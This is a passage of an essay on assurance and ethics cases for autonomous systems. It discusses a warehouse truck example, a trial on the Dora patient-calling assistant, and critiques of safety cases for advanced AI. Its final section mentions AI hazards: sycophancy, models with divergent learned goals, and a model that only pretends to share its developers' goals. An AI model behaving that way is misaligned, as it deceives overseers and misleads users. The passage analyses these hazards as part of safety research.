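In the last step, the groups agree to the service on several conditions. The council publishes air quality measurements and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold. The area gets physical changes that protect vulnerable pedestrians. Residents are consulted again about whether the cars have altered their daily habits. The companies guarantee passengers' privacy, and taxi drivers receive compensation such as retraining.

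The example contains no likelihoods or severities, so it illustrates the format without testing it. Experience with real robotaxis in San Francisco provides a partial check. Fire and ambulance crews there had some of the worst trouble with driverless cars, but they aren't among the groups in the example. Their patients were presumably residents, but a team that considered residents only as pedestrians and neighbours would not have thought of them as people waiting for an ambulance.

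The second step does find problems that a hazard analysis would miss. The contract cleaners who work in the warehouse at night get no benefit from the trucks and could be hit by one. Under the template, the company would have to remove the risk or give them something in return. But it could technically meet the first rule by giving them a free coffee, because they would then no longer bear *only* risk, and the rule about compensation sets no minimum.

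### A trial on a telephone assistant

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applies the template to Dora, a system from the company Ufonia that telephones patients, for instance after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora at the time.

The conventional evidence for Dora was good. It flagged about 94% of the patients whom an eye specialist would have flagged, and correctly cleared about 86% of the rest. In routine use, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call (60%) no longer needed an appointment.

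Over four workshops, the researchers went through the principles for patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and the developer. The benefits to patients and providers had solid support. The surprising findings were about clinicians. Dora might free them for more demanding work, but it might also leave them with only difficult cases and burn them out faster. Trainees could lose the practice they get from routine calls. Nobody had settled who would be liable if a clinician wrongly followed or ignored Dora's recommendation.

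Individual clinicians also had little say in whether their hospital used Dora, and little control over it once it had its list of patients. Dora can call 80 patients at the same time. Letting clinicians step into each call would give them more control but remove much of the benefit.

Another concern was that patients with poor English or cognitive impairments can't use Dora. They may still benefit indirectly, because in one cataract service the average time to follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four. Proposals from the workshops included a choice of a human caller, a number to ring with concerns, and clear rules about clinicians' responsibility.

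The trial is fair evidence that the template draws attention to people whom a safety analysis neglects. Ufonia's earlier failure analysis had covered harm to patients much more thoroughly than harm to staff. But no second team tried another method, so nobody knows whether an ordinary discussion would have found the same problems.

It is weaker as evidence that the template leads to sound verdicts. The researchers found no clearly unacceptable combination of risk and benefit, provided that the limits on autonomy were not "undue", but they had been unable to decide whether those limits were undue. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, which the University of York calls its partner in the evaluation. Frontline clinicians and patient representatives were to join in later workshops, so the people who seemed to bear a disproportionate share of the risk had not yet been properly represented.

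### The BIG argument and the Turing Institute's method

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) joins the ethics argument to the engineering, since the two could easily end up in separate documents. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside concerns such as privacy and equity, and makes the compromises between them explicit. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that a reader can trace a decision from one to another. A grounded case follows established safety practice, for example by fitting the case to its context and the effort to the risk.

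The ethics template is at the top. Below it is a safety argument for the whole system in its surroundings, and below that is an argument for the AI component. For the truck, the company and its workers would agree at the top level on what risk is tolerable, and the engineers would take that as their target. If the network then turned out to fail to detect wheelchair users, the engineers would have to report this to the company and workers, because the risk would no longer be the one they had agreed to.

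*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) applies the BIG argument to general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, such as clinical assistants. The context is hard to supply for this kind of AI because the developer of a language model does not know whether a hospital or a car maker will use it. The hospital knows its patients but not how the developer trained the model, so neither can write the whole assurance case alone.

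The Alan Turing Institute's method is less prescriptive. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, describes the method's main tool, which is free software. A team picks a goal, preferably early in the design, breaks it into claims and attaches evidence. The team can start from a template, publish the result and receive comments. *Fair by design* (2024) applies the method to fairness. A team can start small by choosing one goal at a time, but a company could also publish an excellent case for explainability and never write one for fairness.

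Researchers have tried the method in several fields. Van Praag, Habli and colleagues (2024) reported on a digital health project that included workshops. In *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins*, Burr, Anderson and colleagues (2024) applied it to digital twins, which are computer models of real objects or systems. Their work included a survey and two case studies, one from the British Antarctic Survey and one on models of the heart and blood vessels. Studies like these can show whether people find a method usable, but not whether it makes a system fairer. The institute itself warns that a good case may take a lot of time and needs many participants.

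### A combined case for the truck

In a short assurance case for the truck, the top claim could be that the company may run the truck in this warehouse at its present speed and with its present software. Four other claims support the top claim. All the details are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance criterion | Owner | What reopens it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional safety: the truck stops in time for people in the closed aisle | Hardware calculation, braking tests, staged entries | At most 2 failures per 1,000 entries, counting breakdowns and missed people together | The maker's functional safety manager | A near miss, more frequent entries, any retraining |
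| Security: intruders cannot control the truck or copy its pictures | Threat analysis, attempted break-ins by hired testers | No known attack that an intruder could finish before staff notice and disconnect him | The warehouse company's head of security | A newly published flaw, or an AI model that breaks into better-defended test networks |
| Equal protection: the truck detects every listed group well enough | Separate staged entries for each group | The same limit on missed people for each group as for everyone | The maker's test manager, who does not report to the network's developers | Retraining, a new uniform, a worker from a group that nobody tested |
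| Effects on workers: the trucks do not exhaust people, make them careless or spy on them | Anonymous surveys, observation in the aisles, a check that pictures are deleted | Stress no worse than at a similar site without trucks; at most one worker in ten steps out without looking; pictures gone within a minute | The warehouse company's occupational health manager | A new bonus scheme, a longer peak season, a request from the workers' representative |

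With the claims side by side, the teams can avoid using the same allowance twice, which they could easily do if they worked separately. The hardware engineers might use the whole allowance of 2 failures per 1,000 entries for breakdowns while the AI developers use it again for missed people. The truck would then fail in almost 4 entries per 1,000, so somebody has to divide the allowance. If the company tests the camera every month instead of every six months, the camera uses about 0.2 of the 2 failures. The computer and brakes use another 0.3, which leaves 1.5 for missed people. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 2,000 independent trials without a miss for each group.

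The workers' claim relies partly on a comparison with another site, because no one has established a tolerable level of stress. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments as one accepted type, alongside arguments from risk models and from recognised standards. The other site may itself be very stressful, which would weaken the comparison, so the case should state this doubt next to the survey results.

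Suppose that the network fails the test for wheelchair users. The developers lower its confidence threshold, and it passes on the next attempt. But each truck now makes 20 unnecessary stops per shift instead of 4. The trucks behind it catch up, several arrive at the packing stations together, and the packers' stress scores rise above those at the other site. The claim about equal protection now holds, but the claim about workers no longer does.

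The site director should settle this, because she controls the number of trucks and the delivery targets, whereas each owner could solve the problem by giving up the other's criterion. She hears both owners and the workers' representative, and she may not relax either criterion to meet a deadline. She therefore has to run fewer trucks, which reduces output by, say, 5%. This is allowed because output isn't one of the four claims. If she finds the reduction too large, she can propose a different limit on stress, but she has to do so openly and get the packers' agreement.

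A team responsible only for functional safety would have approved the lower threshold at once, because an unnecessary stop is safe.

### Bias, paperwork and self-assessment

People who set out to show that a truck is safe tend to find reasons why it is. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) cites this criticism from Nancy Leveson, who helped to develop STPA. She argues that developers should instead try to show when a system can become unsafe. The last column of the truck's table helps a little, because the owners commit there in advance to what would count against their claims. Paying somebody to look for people the truck fails to detect would help more.

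Some researchers on advanced AI have suggested reviewing the safety case alongside a full "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Neither objection shows that reviewing both documents would fail to reduce bias.

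The worst outcome is an assurance case that nobody uses, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and left many hazards unresolved, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A thick safety case like this can do harm because others stop looking for hazards when they trust it.

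Adding ethical claims could make this worse, since more claims mean more documentation and fewer people able to check it. The best protection is probably to keep the list of claims short and tie each one to an action in the warehouse, such as slowing the trucks when a survey shows that workers are stressed. If the survey results are bad and the trucks don't slow down, workers will have little reason to trust the case.

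Measurement is a harder problem. Porter and colleagues concede that nobody has settled how to measure many non-physical harms or what level is tolerable. Kaas and colleagues add that no common scale exists for comparing, say, a patient's health with a doctor's professional competence. The truck's case avoids adding such things together by giving each claim its own criterion, but choosing the criteria still takes judgement. The limit of one worker in ten, for example, is a guess, though someone can check it later.

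A developer that writes its own ethics case has a strong incentive to judge its own work acceptable. Burr and Leslie want affected people to take part, partly to guard against "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethical language only for appearance. Participation has little value if the company chooses the participants and can ignore them. In the truck's case, the workers' representative can reopen a claim without the owner's consent, which gives the representative more power than taking part in a workshop would. This is still a weaker check than an outside assessor who can refuse approval, as exists for some physical hazards.

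### Whether physical safety can be traded away

Critics of a wider definition of safety fear that companies will offset injuries against other benefits. The template guards against this by requiring a separate test for harm before anyone weighs it against benefits. Only "tolerable" risks go into the table that the committee discusses.

The safeguard has a gap, though. The test applies to the claim that the system causes no *unjustified* harm, and Porter and colleagues accept that a risk may be justified because the people who bear it also benefit, or because the benefits are overriding. This is plainly right for the medical emergencies they have in mind. But a warehouse company could use the same words to defend a truck that delivers faster and hits more people, and benefits would then have entered the calculation before the committee met.

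The remedy is to set the physical safety limit first, as the SIL calculation does with tolerable risk, and to allow later discussion to tighten the limit but not loosen it. The site director in the example could reduce the number of trucks but had no authority to raise the limit of 2 failures per 1,000.

### Whether assurance cases prevent harm

It is hard to tell whether assurance cases improve outcomes, even for physical safety. Britain introduced offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so nobody could tell how much of any later fall in accidents was due to the safety cases. Major accidents are so rare that a real improvement might take decades to appear in the figures. The Nimrod crash shows that a bad safety case can fail to prevent a disaster, but it doesn't show that good ones are useless.

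There is even less evidence on whether ethics cases work. Porter and colleagues suggest three early signs of success: people can complete such a case, it reveals issues other methods miss, and it leads to concrete changes that make the effects fairer. The Dora trial showed that a team could work through the steps, and it gave some evidence that the process reveals issues other methods miss. It also produced proposals for changes, but Kaas and colleagues don't report that anyone carried them out.

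Researchers should be able to run a better study of the non-physical claims, because stress and carelessness are much more common than explosions. A company with forty warehouses could introduce the trucks in all of them but require a combined case in only twenty, chosen at random. After a year, researchers could compare the two groups on stress, near misses and the number of people who step out without looking.

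### Safety cases for advanced AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop some of the most capable general-purpose models, also include safety cases in their safety policies. AISI planned research on safety cases, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. An influential proposal by Clymer and colleagues concentrates on catastrophes, defined as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".

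In their 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues question this threshold. They ask whether a model that has learned a somewhat different goal from the one its developers intended is a hazard from the beginning or only once thousands of deaths are foreseeable, and who decides. They also mention that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may amplify bias or cause psychological harm. A model could do this to millions of people without coming near the threshold.

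Researchers who focus on catastrophe can reasonably reply that assessing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon takes different evidence and experts from assessing whether it flatters its users. A case that covered everything might also cover the worst outcomes badly. These are reasons to write separate claims, but they don't justify calling a model "safe" when only the claim about catastrophic risk has been established.

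Feakins and colleagues also object to the timing of these cases. They say most of them justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have found nothing wrong with it, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. Timing also affects which harms developers can address. If they consider sycophancy at the start, they can still change the training data or the reward, but after training they may have little left to adjust except a filter.

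They also point out that safety and security cases have historically been separate, and that a "national security safety case" would surprise a safety engineer. For general-purpose models, the two are hard to keep completely separate, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, and every safety claim that relied on them then fails. The truck's safety claims also depend on security, though on a smaller scale, so its security claim belongs in the same case as the others, even though different people are responsible for it.

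Their worked example is narrower than their criticism. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. It uses evidence from the model's whole life cycle, from training to use, but does not cover everyday harms.

An assurance case that covers more than physical safety would need some care in how it combines risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that if the end of humanity counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible probability of it gives an infinite risk. A developer who combined all harms into one total could then justify any amount of sycophancy by the slightest reduction in that probability. If the two harms had separate claims and criteria, the model would have to meet the criteria for each.
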